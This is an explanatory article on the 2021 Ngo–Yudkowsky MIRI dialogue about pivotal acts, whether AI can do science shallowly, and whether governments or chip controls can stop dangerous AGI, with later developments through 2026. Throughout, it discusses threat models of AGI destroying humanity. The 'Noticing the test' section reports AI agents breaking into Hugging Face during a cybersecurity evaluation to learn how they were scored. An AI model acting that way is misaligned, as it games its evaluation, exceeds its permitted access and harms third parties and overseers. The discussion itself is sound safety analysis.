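# The Ngo–Yudkowsky dialogue on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts

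## What was the conversation, and what is a pivotal act?

*Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts* is the transcript of an October 2021 online chat between Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI safe, published it on 21 February 2022. Ngo and Yudkowsky argue about whether an AI could do original science without becoming dangerous, and whether governments, or AI systems too limited to be a threat, could protect the world from dangerous AI.

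The dangerous kind of AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can reason and learn across roughly the whole range of tasks that humans can. Narrow AI, such as a Go program, is very good at one kind of task and useless at most others. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AGI looked very difficult. They disagreed about how much AI could accomplish before anyone had to face that problem in full, and about what the rest of the world would do in the meantime.

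### The people and the series

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a podcast interview from the March after the debate, Filan (2022) introduced Ngo as working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI after being a research engineer at DeepMind. Ngo said in the chat that devising concrete governance plans was in some sense his full-time job, and that he still felt well behind people who had thought about governance for longer. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, moderated. The researcher Carl Shulman joined briefly when the talk turned to arms control treaties.

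Ngo and Yudkowsky wrote in a private Discord channel, one of several that MIRI had set up for a series of debates among AI safety researchers. MIRI published the logs with only typos fixed and a few messages moved for clarity. Its index of the series, the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, lists this chat under 4 October, in the third and final part. It was the last exchange between the two men in the series. They had already debated the difficulty of alignment, starting on 5 September, and the growth of AI capabilities, on 14 September. On 25 September, Ngo had circulated a document setting out his position.

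Between those sessions, Yudkowsky was debating takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano expected a soft takeoff, in which developers steadily scale up existing technology and its impact grows fairly predictably. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, in which AGI arrives by surprise and can soon save or destroy the world. In September he told Ngo he guessed it would take less than five years to go from AI with odd but roughly human ability to AI that destroys the world if someone turns up its power. Ngo expected a slower passage, which is much of the reason he was relatively optimistic about governments.

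### What the term means

A pivotal act, as Ngo and Yudkowsky used the term, is a single large action that stops anyone from building a world-destroying AI. It is usually imagined as the work of a small group with an AGI's help. The idea came up in the first minutes of their September conversation. Yudkowsky wrote that, in the best case, very few groups would have AGI for three months to two years. During that time, somebody would have to "flip the gameboard" by doing something that kept later arrivals from destroying the world.

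Yudkowsky's formal definition is broader, covering "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It comes with a warning that this is a guarded term, meaning one that people will want to stretch but should not. A later post that quotes the definition, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, explains that the warning was needed because the term spread quickly once the MIRI conversations came out, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. In the guarded sense, a pivotal act has to leave the situation different in kind, so a useful paper on AI safety or a somewhat better-informed public does not count.

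Yudkowsky's standard, deliberately crude example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them to melt all the GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He did not propose to do this. The machines would have to work in the open world, amid endless complications, which would demand far more alignment than a sensible plan should. He had another act in mind that he thought would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable. He used the GPU example instead so that he could tell anyone outraged by it that he had no such plan. In *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of arguments, he called the example a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires.

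The stand-in gives a sense of scale, but it leaves the central claim hard to check. Yudkowsky did not name the act he favoured in either text, so nobody else can judge whether it would work or how much alignment it would need.

### How MIRI came to the idea

MIRI's early aim was more ambitious. It wanted to build a "Friendly AI", a fully aligned system that could be trusted to act on humanity's behalf, and Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had once tried to set up a project to build one. By September 2016, the institute had put a more limited goal first. In a fundraising statement, MIRI (2016) wrote that in the long term it wanted a weak version of alignment, for limited systems just capable enough to help prevent AI accidents and misuse. "Full" alignment, for highly capable and autonomous systems, could wait until the very long term, when humanity would have time to get it right.

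A year later MIRI (2017) gave the reasoning in more detail, working backwards from a good future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what it wanted, because people who rush irreversible decisions are likely to make catastrophic ones. First, someone had to end the "acute risk period", when some group could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI expected this to require new technology, and thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have an AGI carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks. The AGI should be "minimal", with no more capability than those tasks required, since every added capability would make alignment harder. The project building it would also need a technical lead over its competitors, tight security and a real understanding of how its system worked. MIRI did not think any existing project met all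 of its conditions.

Some readers took this to mean that MIRI planned to build the AGI itself. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected them by explaining that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, and that MIRI's own work concerned only the last step in the chain, helping future developers choose designs that they could align. The pivotal act of the 2021 conversations is the middle step of the same chain, with the AGI's task pictured as a single decisive action.

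### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky asked readers of the conversations not to call any one point his "main" argument, because what he stressed depended on whom he was talking to. The order below draws on the September conversation and the numbered points of *AGI Ruin*.

1. Many groups will be able to build AGI. The chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky's figure in 2022 was five more groups within two years of the first. If the strongest actors all hold back, they only postpone the date, unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide. *Ngo doubts this step in part.* He thought governments might restrict compute, the processing power that AI needs, and that the United States and China could put heavy pressure on other countries.

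2. One careless group is enough for disaster. An AGI that is safe at one level of computing power may be lethal at a higher one, and sooner or later someone will turn it up. *Ngo did not dispute this,* though he was unsure how long the world would have between near-human AGI and the kind that threatens everyone.

3. So an early, careful group must stop the rest. Building something harmless does not help. A sponge is perfectly safe, Yudkowsky wrote, and it does nothing to keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. *Ngo doubts this step.* He objected that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default", but agreed to work within it for the sake of the discussion.

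4. An AI able to help with that must be powerful enough to be dangerous. If the job needed only human ability, people could do it today, and Yudkowsky knew of no act that they could. An AI that works out what humans cannot is no longer safe by virtue of being weak. *This is the step Ngo contested at greatest length.* He expected AI to become superhuman at many kinds of research while still lacking the drive and persistence to seize power.

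If all four hold, the careful group has to align a dangerous system before it has had a chance to learn from a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky thought alignment techniques were nowhere near good enough for that. He objected when Ngo's summary said flatly that they "will not be" good enough, because he was describing where people's current behaviour led, and they could behave differently.

Ngo suggested three alternatives in September. The first was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than humans could. Yudkowsky answered that this would mean letting an AI write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than having it design nanomachines. The second was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could run a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. The third was to produce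 evidence of the danger compelling enough that the key decision-makers would hold back progress. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would find the last two not pivotal enough.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, and the support for it is weaker than Yudkowsky's tone suggests. In *AGI Ruin* he states that no weak pivotal act exists. His evidence is partly that stopping every other developer on Earth takes a great deal of power, and partly that people who looked for a weak pivotal act had not found one. A failed search by a small community is some evidence, but not proof. Yudkowsky did tell Ngo, though, that if anyone had shown him a pivotal act made up entirely of proving mathematical theorems, he would have dropped everything else to pursue it, because a theorem-prover seemed to him much easier to build without the dangerous parts.

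### What they talked about on 4 October

The phrase "pivotal act" is in the title of the October chat but hardly appears in the chat itself. Ngo and Yudkowsky were asking what could end the "acute risk period", as MIRI calls it, and whether that would take a dangerous AGI. For about two and a half hours, they discussed whether a system without deep understanding could do original scientific research, perhaps even design nanotechnology. If it could, safe AI might be enough to end that period. Ngo then followed a suggestion Soares had made during a break, to discuss concrete ways for things to go right, and the last 45 minutes were mostly about politics.

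Ngo was wary of being specific, but he argued in general terms that a technology becomes easier to control once people know its details. Nobody could have planned nuclear arms control well without knowing how uranium enrichment works, he said, and restricting compute looked much less promising before modern machine learning came to depend on it. Yudkowsky replied that countries had also learned the details of biological weapons and signed treaties, but the treaties failed. Shulman said they failed because the great powers cared little about bioweapons and agreed to no verification, whereas the nuclear and chemical agreements had verification and worked. He added that the AI equivalent would be for governments to sign a pleasant statement of safety principles and then all build AGI anyway, which Yudkowsky found entirely plausible.

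They spent longest on the nuclear comparison. Ngo suspected that if Yudkowsky had been told in the 1930s how the next eighty years would go, he would have called the story "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky half agreed, and said that the bomb had gone surprisingly well. But he argued that nobody gains by starting a nuclear war and not every country can mine uranium, whereas AGI would produce more and more wealth as its owners made it more powerful, until it killed everyone without warning. He granted that if governments controlled all the AI training chips, they might keep a tamer sort of AGI locked away for seven years, even while better software cut its hardware needs 44-fold, a rate Ngo had taken from an OpenAI analysis. This tamer AGI would have to come with clear warnings of where the danger began and offer no temptation to go further, and he did not expect AGI to be like that.

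*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* records an exchange from that same evening in the margins of Ngo's September document. Yudkowsky had thought an international ban on AI would take cooperation on the scale of a world war. Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which runs through one Dutch maker of lithography machines, ASML. Yudkowsky accepted that this might somewhat reduce the cooperation needed. Shulman guessed that if ASML vanished, the world would take more than two years but less than ten to replace it, and Yudkowsky thought that reasonable. On those estimates, controlling the chips could gain years, but only for as long as governments kept others from rebuilding the supply chain.

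Ngo had also moved, in the opposite direction. He expected governments and society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. In the same document he conceded that the measures he had in mind would need more than that, and that he had been too optimistic about governance at the start. By October he was defending the political route with less confidence than the order of the debate suggests. He ended the chat by saying that he needed to find governance plans he was excited about, and that this would probably take quite a long time.

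Soares closed the log with the two disagreements he thought remained. The first was whether "deep generality" is a sound concept, that is, whether some kind of broad, deep thinking quickly turns a harmless AI into a frightening one. It also included whether the systems people build will acquire this kind of thinking before systems without it have ended the acute risk period. The second was how easily politics, or unthreatening AI alone, could end that period. Soares suspected that the second would have to wait until Ngo had worked out his governance strategies, and he hoped to make more progress on the first.

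## Can an AI do science without thinking deeply?

Yudkowsky distinguished shallow cognition, which recombines patterns a system has already learned, from deep cognition, which invents new concepts, questions and plans in domains where nobody can supply the patterns beforehand. He considered the cognition of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, shallow, and he thought real science needed deep cognition. Ngo doubted that the distinction was so sharp.

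### Ngo's three claims

In the October chat, Ngo and Yudkowsky started from an argument that Ngo boiled down to three claims:

1. Before anyone builds AGI, AIs will be better at scientific research than a "village idiot".
2. A village idiot already has the core of general intelligence, which Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees lack.
3. A village idiot and Einstein have very similar brains, so it would be surprising if narrow AI got past the first and then stalled before reaching the second.

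"Village idiot" was Yudkowsky's own phrase from earlier writing. He now thought it misleading because it suggests a damaged mind. Ngo suggested using a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence instead.

The argument is that if narrow AI can overtake the weakest human reasoners, then a lack of general intelligence isn't holding it back at that level, and by Yudkowsky's own account the best reasoners are only a little further ahead. Yudkowsky rejected the premise. He suspected that gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by small corrections, would stall below the level of the village idiot unless it also produced general intelligence. Ngo called that a strong prediction. Yudkowsky did concede that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional to world-beating.

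In his September document, Ngo had argued that there is a continuum from memorising patterns to understanding. He reasoned that to store more and more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so he could claim little credit for his view's fit with the evidence.

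Yudkowsky accepted the mechanism and denied only that it could make GPT-like designs think as deeply as humans. Earlier kinds of network had trouble with patterns that GPT's design later handled, and he expected GPT's design to hit a limit of its own.

### Chimps, humans and thresholds

Ngo thought Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sharp change was that humans had reached the Moon despite being closely related to chimpanzees. Ngo doubted that human brains run a fundamentally new algorithm, because they are too similar to chimp brains and evolution had too little time. He pointed to three smaller differences: humans have bigger brains, small adaptations of motivation and attention (infants fix on language and mimicry, for instance), and a rich culture to grow up in. On this account, chimps have a fair amount of general intelligence, but it was never selected for developing technology because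 they had no accumulating culture that would have made this useful. AIs train on human culture from the start, so they should not get the same late jump.

Ngo extended the idea with a thought experiment about a species with a chimp's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimps are to physical survival. He claimed this species would be superhuman at research, even in new fields. He also called the case pretty weird and wondered whether it added much.

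A second analogy had more bearing on safety. Ngo thought an AI trained only to answer questions would have about as much trouble acting in the world as chimps have doing science. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher commenting on the draft, objected that predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than surviving in a chimp troop and doing science. Nobody has tested this cleanly since, because developers went on to train their question-answering models to act as agents.

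Yudkowsky answered the chimp argument by saying that history is full of thresholds, and that culture was one for humans. He said people imagine AI will have none because they don't yet know how its story will go, and so assume it is simple. Ngo replied that humans will do whatever AIs cannot, which should smooth out the jumps, whereas early humans had no smarter species to help them.

Shulman, in the margins of the September document, described a threshold that can appear even if progress is gradual. A small, smooth gain in a system's reliability can look like a leap in what it can do. If a reasoner gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, it will finish a chain of 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish the chain without error about 90% of the time.

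They also disagreed about computing power. Yudkowsky said that people can run more of an AI but cannot join brains together. Ngo answered that it was hard, in 2021, to make a trained network use extra compute while it worked on a problem. Yudkowsky replied that, in that case, someone would probably invent a better design before general intelligence arrived. He was right about this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI was spending roughly three hours of compute on each of several hundred open mathematical problems, and had earlier used swarms of 10,000 agents.

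### GPT-3 against a person with a textbook

Ngo wanted an experiment that could distinguish between their views. He thought that GPT-3, with the right prompt, might already talk more sensibly about advanced science than a 10th-percentile person, and that GPT-4 was even more likely to do so. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 fell far short of such a person.

Ngo proposed a test in which a person would study an introductory economics textbook for a month. The person and GPT-3 would then both answer what inflation is, whether it rises when the government prints money, and what happens to a price when supply increases. The question was whether 0.5%, 5% or 50% of people would beat GPT-3.

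Yudkowsky would not give a number. He said the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. In a fair comparison, the person would read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation, write new ones, and hear from a judge whether they passed for real. He imagined paying someone to spend a year with an editor learning to produce "better nonsense" than GPT-3's.

Even if they had settled the dispute over training data, the result would not have changed Yudkowsky's mind. He said GPT-3 could be superhuman at remixing sentences about economics, and that this would have even less to do with scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic does. In his view, "publication factories" of trained academics already rearranged scientific sentences with more sophistication than GPT-3 and produced little real progress.

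Ngo then proposed a harder case, in which a later GPT could hold its own in debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or ones it had read online. Ngo thought novelty was hard to verify and a very high bar, since most professors may never have made an argument that no other professor had made, so he accepted points the model had read. Yudkowsky replied that the model could then do this without any ability to do science. He added that even favourable peer review would not impress him, and cited three MIT students who had fooled journals with a program that generated nonsense.

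Ngo called the position reasonable but hard to test. That is a fair complaint, because critics have very little evidence to use against it if fluency, exam answers and published papers don't count. Still, Yudkowsky had named one thing that would count, a good point that nobody on Earth had made before. It is hard to check whether a point in economics is new, but a solution to a well-known open problem in mathematics is new almost by definition.

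They then argued about how hard science is for people. Ngo asked what would happen if everyone's IQ fell by 30 points, and Yudkowsky said that such a civilisation might never build AGI. Ngo found it a suspicious coincidence that humans should be only just intelligent enough. Yudkowsky thought it was no coincidence, because if a less intelligent species could do science, one would already have done it and be having this conversation. Ngo replied that this argument applies better to civilisation than to science, since people can improve a plough by trial and error but can't discover relativity that way.

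Yudkowsky's reasoning explains why the first species to invent science would be barely able to do so. It applies much less to an AI that is built after science exists and can read all of it.

### What AlphaFold lacked

The discussion got further once they had a concrete example. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology, partly because a pivotal act might need an invention on that scale. He meant something like a working version of the molecular machines in Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. He doubted that humanity would find a way to invent them by shallow thinking before it built a deep AGI.

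Ngo asked which mental steps the invention would take. Yudkowsky was wary of helping AI developers, but he listed a few:

- throwing away generalisations that had governed earlier answers, and even earlier questions;
- inventing new ways to represent a question;
- working out which questions to ask, and making plans to answer them.

A system would have to do all this in unfamiliar domains, where simulating a billion training examples would cost too much.

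Ngo suggested that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did only a very small part of the work of science, since it could not generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed emphatically, saying that it lacked the concepts, the machinery to invent them and the machinery to use them. When Ngo proposed that another narrow system could generate the missing training data, Yudkowsky answered that this wouldn't solve the problem, because the second system would also need data that nobody has.

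One of Yudkowsky's supporting examples is weaker than it sounded in the chat. Ngo suggested that deep principles were not crucial to building early engines. Yudkowsky said that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat, and Ngo did not dispute this. But Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics. Careful measurement of heat did help James Watt improve them. Still, tinkerers deserve somewhat more credit than Ngo claimed for them.

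Yudkowsky then connected this power to danger by asking why such a system would not also notice that the world contains humans, and notice itself. He left this as a question, but the reasoning is easy to supply. An ability to form concepts and plans in any unfamiliar domain would not naturally be limited to chemistry. The lab, the people running it and the computer the system runs on also affect whether a plan succeeds.

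Ngo suggested that discovery might instead depend on flashes of insight, produced by a system that matches patterns with little connection to what happens in the world afterwards. Yudkowsky flatly rejected this. He said that insights come to people who are looking in the right places, and that past success and failure trained them where to look. Ngo granted that Yudkowsky's account was probably closer to the truth for human scientists, but he was unsure how much of this was because evolution had barely optimised humans for science. In sport, for which evolution has optimised humans far more, he said that a coach tells players what to practise and the players rely almost entirely on their trained intuitions.

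Ngo found the AlphaFold point "fairly persuasive", though he expected people to find ever cleverer uses for narrow systems. Thinking about nanotechnology also made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp jump, but it made him expect AGI later, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow AI. He said he could not tell how much of the effect came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic.

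### Mathematics fell first

Near the end of this part of the chat, Ngo predicted that mathematics is like Go "and therefore can be done shallowly". He expected it to need new techniques, but a smaller change than the one from chess programs to Go programs. Yudkowsky had the same sense, but said mathematics might not be quite as shallow as Go. He had already corrected Ngo on this in September, writing that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ended. He wrote that designing nanomachinery was a different order of problem, and that it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery offered a path to a pivotal act.

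On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

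It was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, the best models were mocked for failing at multiplication, and in mid-2025 they matched the world's best high-school students. This supports Ngo's third claim, since in mathematics AI did not stall between the level of a weak reasoner and that of a genius.

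Both men were also right to expect AI to succeed in mathematics before nanotechnology. It is much harder to say whether the models did the mathematics "shallowly". Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 as counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute search. Yet some of the general proofs seem to recombine known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field. He calls both solutions deeply creative.

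That could be a shallow system matching patterns at enormous scale, but mathematicians admire the same thing in one another. The Riemann proof is no easier to classify. Alpöge's attempt to turn it into readable prose ran past 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### The forecast about science papers

For the rest of science, Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write reasonable and correct papers. His answer was still "largely 'nope'" for GPT-5, which he imagined as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He would be surprised if people got such papers out of shallow systems by any method within five years, but he could not rule it out. A system might conceivably be a skilled scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

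The first part held, and the second roughly held for the GPT-5 of 2025. In November 2025, OpenAI and outside scientists published *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies in which the model contributed steps to research that humans were directing. It includes four new mathematical results, which the human authors checked and described as modest. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, did better. In 2026 it solved one of Paul Erdős's problems about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on the problem, judged the proof worthy of "The Book", Erdős's imaginary volume of perfect proofs.

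The five years ended on 4 October 2026. Two days later, OpenAI released its several hundred mathematics preprints. It had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and it counted 63% of the 372 it published as fully solved. Leech and colleagues noted that 42% came with complete Lean proofs, that OpenAI had already withdrawn three, and that another 14 had needed repairs. In mathematics, then, AI was writing correct papers in large numbers almost exactly on the date he had considered.

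This does not simply refute Yudkowsky, for two reasons. The first is that GPT-5 was not the system he had described. OpenAI trained it and its successors to predict text, but also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting tasks right. Earlier in the chat, Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could reach human level just by enlarging GPT-3 to 300 trillion parameters, and developers took a different route. Ngo came closer to describing that route in his document, where he listed reinforcement learning on bounded tasks among the likely ingredients of AGI and expected it to change the strategic landscape before more open-ended training did.

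The second reason is less flattering to Yudkowsky. He accepted that a system might learn shallow things that "add up to deep stuff", and he thought a system able to do science had probably gone past safe shallowness. He could therefore explain a model's failure at science by calling it shallow and its success by calling it deep, so neither result would count against his forecast unless somebody could measure depth separately.

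His list of steps for inventing nanotechnology suggests what to measure. One step was working out which questions to ask. The October results are little evidence that an AI can do this, because OpenAI posed the problems and its model only had to solve them. The Riemann proof does not settle the question either, since Alpöge guided the search. Mathematics also doesn't involve the costly real-world tests that Yudkowsky stressed.

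Biology is closer to his example. Researchers now use AI to design new proteins as well as to predict the shapes of existing ones, but designing a single protein is still far from building a factory out of proteins. The mathematical results have not closed that gap either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that their ideas would eventually lead to some.

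Ngo's forecast was also partly wrong. He expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of research while remaining far from general, as chess and Go programs had. Instead, general-purpose models did much of this work. Claude, for example, helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and it also writes software and holds everyday conversations. Research ability came early, as Ngo expected, but not in the narrow systems that would have made it reassuring.

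### Noticing the test

That leaves Yudkowsky's question of whether a capable system would notice itself and the people around it. The best public evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

So these agents recognized that they were in a test, that someone was grading it and that they could find out how. They then acted on this outside the bounds of the task. Agents of this kind do model their own situation, though in 2021 people could still hope that systems useful for hard technical work would not. The incident is weaker evidence about science, because these agents were working on security problems, where the job is to look for ways around barriers. A system that only searches for proofs may have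 much less reason to think about who is watching. An interest in the scoring is also not a plan to seize power. But Ngo hoped for AIs that do superhuman research and lack the drive to go beyond it, and developers now build their research systems and their agents from the same general models.

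## Is a pivotal act needed, and is it dangerous to plan one?

No laboratory would need to attempt a pivotal act if governments could stop everyone from building dangerous AGI. Ngo thought governments might at least slow development considerably, but Yudkowsky expected them to do far too little.

### How much effort a ban would take

In his September 2021 document, Ngo proposed a scale for comparing what governments do about different problems. He called the quantity "competent power", meaning how seriously the key decision-makers take a problem, combined with how powerful and competent they are. His benchmarks, from least to most, focused on the United States:

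1. banning chemical and biological weapons
2. fighting COVID, with vaccines, lockdowns and mask mandates
3. limiting the spread of nuclear weapons
4. building the International Space Station, at a US cost of about $75 billion
5. fighting climate change, at a US cost of over $154 billion, "but not very effectively"
6. the Apollo Moon programme, which cost $156 billion and employed 400,000 people at its peak
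7. the First World War
8. the Second World War

Ngo then guessed how much competent power three AI policies would take. He thought the United States and China would need about as much to keep any other country from becoming a leader in AI as the weapons bans took. Enforcing a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much as the fight against climate change, and a joint US–China AGI project about as much as Apollo. He called these guesses "wild speculations" and said he had only just come up with the framework.

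He expected a COVID-sized effort, which on his own scale would be enough to hold back other countries but not to ban autonomous AIs or launch a joint project.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about the policy that would take the least effort. Yudkowsky called Ngo's estimate "wholly false" and said the effort would be closer to that of the First World War. He argued that many countries, including some American allies, would have to shut down chip factories and computing clusters they were profiting from. They would be very reluctant to sign a treaty, especially one that let the United States and China keep advancing, so somebody would have to threaten them with force. Chemical weapons were easier to ban because people hated them and nobody was making a fortune from the equipment. He compared an AI ban to banning modern metal-forging so that nobody could overtake the two powers in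 making aircraft. He wrote that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to gain significant time, and that governments would not come close to that before the world ended.

Yudkowsky also found the order of Ngo's list odd. Political coordination gets harder with every country that has to agree, and much harder if they don't want to. The United States and China could start a joint project by themselves, without threatening anyone, yet Ngo had ranked it as the hardest of the three. This is a good objection, and it makes Ngo's numbers hard to defend.

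So far, governments have done much less than Ngo expected. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed letting the government block dangerous AI models, but no such proposal had become law. This falls far short of lockdowns and a crash vaccine programme, so Yudkowsky's forecast looks better, although a severe enough accident could still change that.

### Lessons from weapons treaties

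Ngo's optimism rested partly on the history of the atomic bomb. He imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that, 30 years after the first bomb, people would be able to build one in their back yards and governments would be too incompetent to stop them. Ngo admitted that he would have had no compelling answer at the time, because the answer lay in details of enrichment that nobody yet knew. He expected AGI to involve more such details, because it is much more complicated than a "really really big bomb".

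In the October chat, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this. Yudkowsky replied that a complication in a technology is not necessarily a way to control it, and that governments do not generally find complicated things easier to control. He said nuclear technology was controlled because uranium was scarce, centrifuges stayed hard to build outside the developed world, and the great powers had no interest in letting the technology spread. Yudkowsky is right about the general rule, since learning how a technology works shows whether there is a way to control it, and sometimes there is none.

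Yudkowsky also thought the incentives were worse than with nuclear weapons, because AGI would make its owners richer the further they pushed it. Ngo pointed out that nuclear technology produces wealth too, through power stations. Yudkowsky answered that reactors are more like narrow AI, since a country gets richer by building more of them and no reactor has an unmarked setting that ends the world. He said AGI would be more like nuclear weapons if more powerful AGI produced no more wealth, if AGI depended only on hardware, and if the button that destroyed the world were clearly labelled.

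The most useful part of the comparison is Shulman's point that the treaties with inspections worked and the one without them, the biological weapons ban, did not. After signing that ban, the Soviet Union built the largest bioweapons programme in history, and the United States could not be certain it was doing so. The treaty also allowed "defensive" research, which Shulman considered basically as bad as offensive research. But he thought chemical weapons were also easier to ban because they had little military use, so states gave up little.

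Compliance with an AI treaty might be reasonably easy to inspect, because large training runs need buildings full of specialised chips. But signatories would have to give up something they badly want, which would be a serious obstacle.

### The chip supply chain

Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban, but he disliked the comparison to metal forging. Forges are cheap and found worldwide, whereas the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain. A ban would be vastly easier if AGI needs a lot of computing power. He added that the leading powers could share the technology with their allies and let them monitor American compliance, which would leave less to fight about.

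This led Yudkowsky to lower his estimate by one step on Ngo's scale. He now thought that locking down AI chips might take only First World War levels of cooperation, rather than the Second World War levels he had assumed. But he doubted that the lockdown would last. Other countries could copy the supply chain, perhaps settling for chips a generation or two behind, and firing cruise missiles at each new factory would again require more cooperation.

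Shulman thought copying it would be slow. China had already spent tens of billions of dollars trying and had captured only some of the market for older chips. A cutting-edge lithography machine has over 100,000 parts, and much of the skill involved isn't written down. He has been broadly right so far, since China still lags well behind in making the most advanced chips.

Better software weakens the lock even if nobody copies the factories. The figure Ngo brought to the chat was a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. If a training run needs 44,000 chips today and efficiency keeps improving at that rate, then after *t* years the same run needs

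44,000 ÷ 44^(*t*/7) chips.

After seven years, the run needs 1,000 chips. If inspectors watch every site with more than 10,000 chips, the run falls below their limit in less than three years, so they have to keep lowering the limit and watching more sites. After 14 years, the run needs only 23 chips, which might fit in a cupboard. By then, governments would have to track chips almost one by one.

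Yudkowsky conceded, with conditions, that the great powers might keep a tame AGI locked up through the first seven of those years. This concession is larger than it looks, because in September he had said the first group to build AGI would have two years at most, and seven would leave much more time for alignment research.

He worried more about a sudden change of method. OpenAI had derived the 44-fold figure from a fixed task, matching the performance of a 2012 image-recognition network, and Yudkowsky said that such gains often look small compared with those from switching algorithms. He feared another shift like the start of deep learning in 2006. Ngo wasn't sure that there had been a shift, since neural networks seemed to have improved fairly continuously for decades. Yudkowsky recalled that when Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its users' film ratings, few of the solutions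 used neural networks. Ngo planned to ask someone who knew the history better.

Chip controls therefore give people years, or perhaps much less time if someone finds a much better algorithm. That may be enough if people use the time well, but it does not end the acute risk period.

### Does anyone need to act alone?

Some later critics deny that the world needs a pivotal act. Others say that a laboratory does harm by planning one, which could be true even if the act were necessary.

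In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Paul Christiano denied that a pivotal act was needed. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger without any single decisive action. They could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the risk, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively, for example by helping defenders fix insecure computers first. He still accepted that powerful AIs might well disempower humanity, and COVID had lowered his confidence that the world would rise to a new challenge.

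Yudkowsky had already dismissed milder measures of this sort in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that an AI that gave the public scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's laboratory. That is a fair objection to any one of Christiano's measures, but his claim is about their combined effect, which depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Each measure can allow time for the next if the dangerous period lasts for years, but they probably can't achieve much together if it lasts for weeks.

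Christiano also argued that a laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret. He acknowledged that success through ordinary policy would be historically unusual, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave human survival by any route. This objection makes the policy route look better and a plan for a pivotal act look worse.

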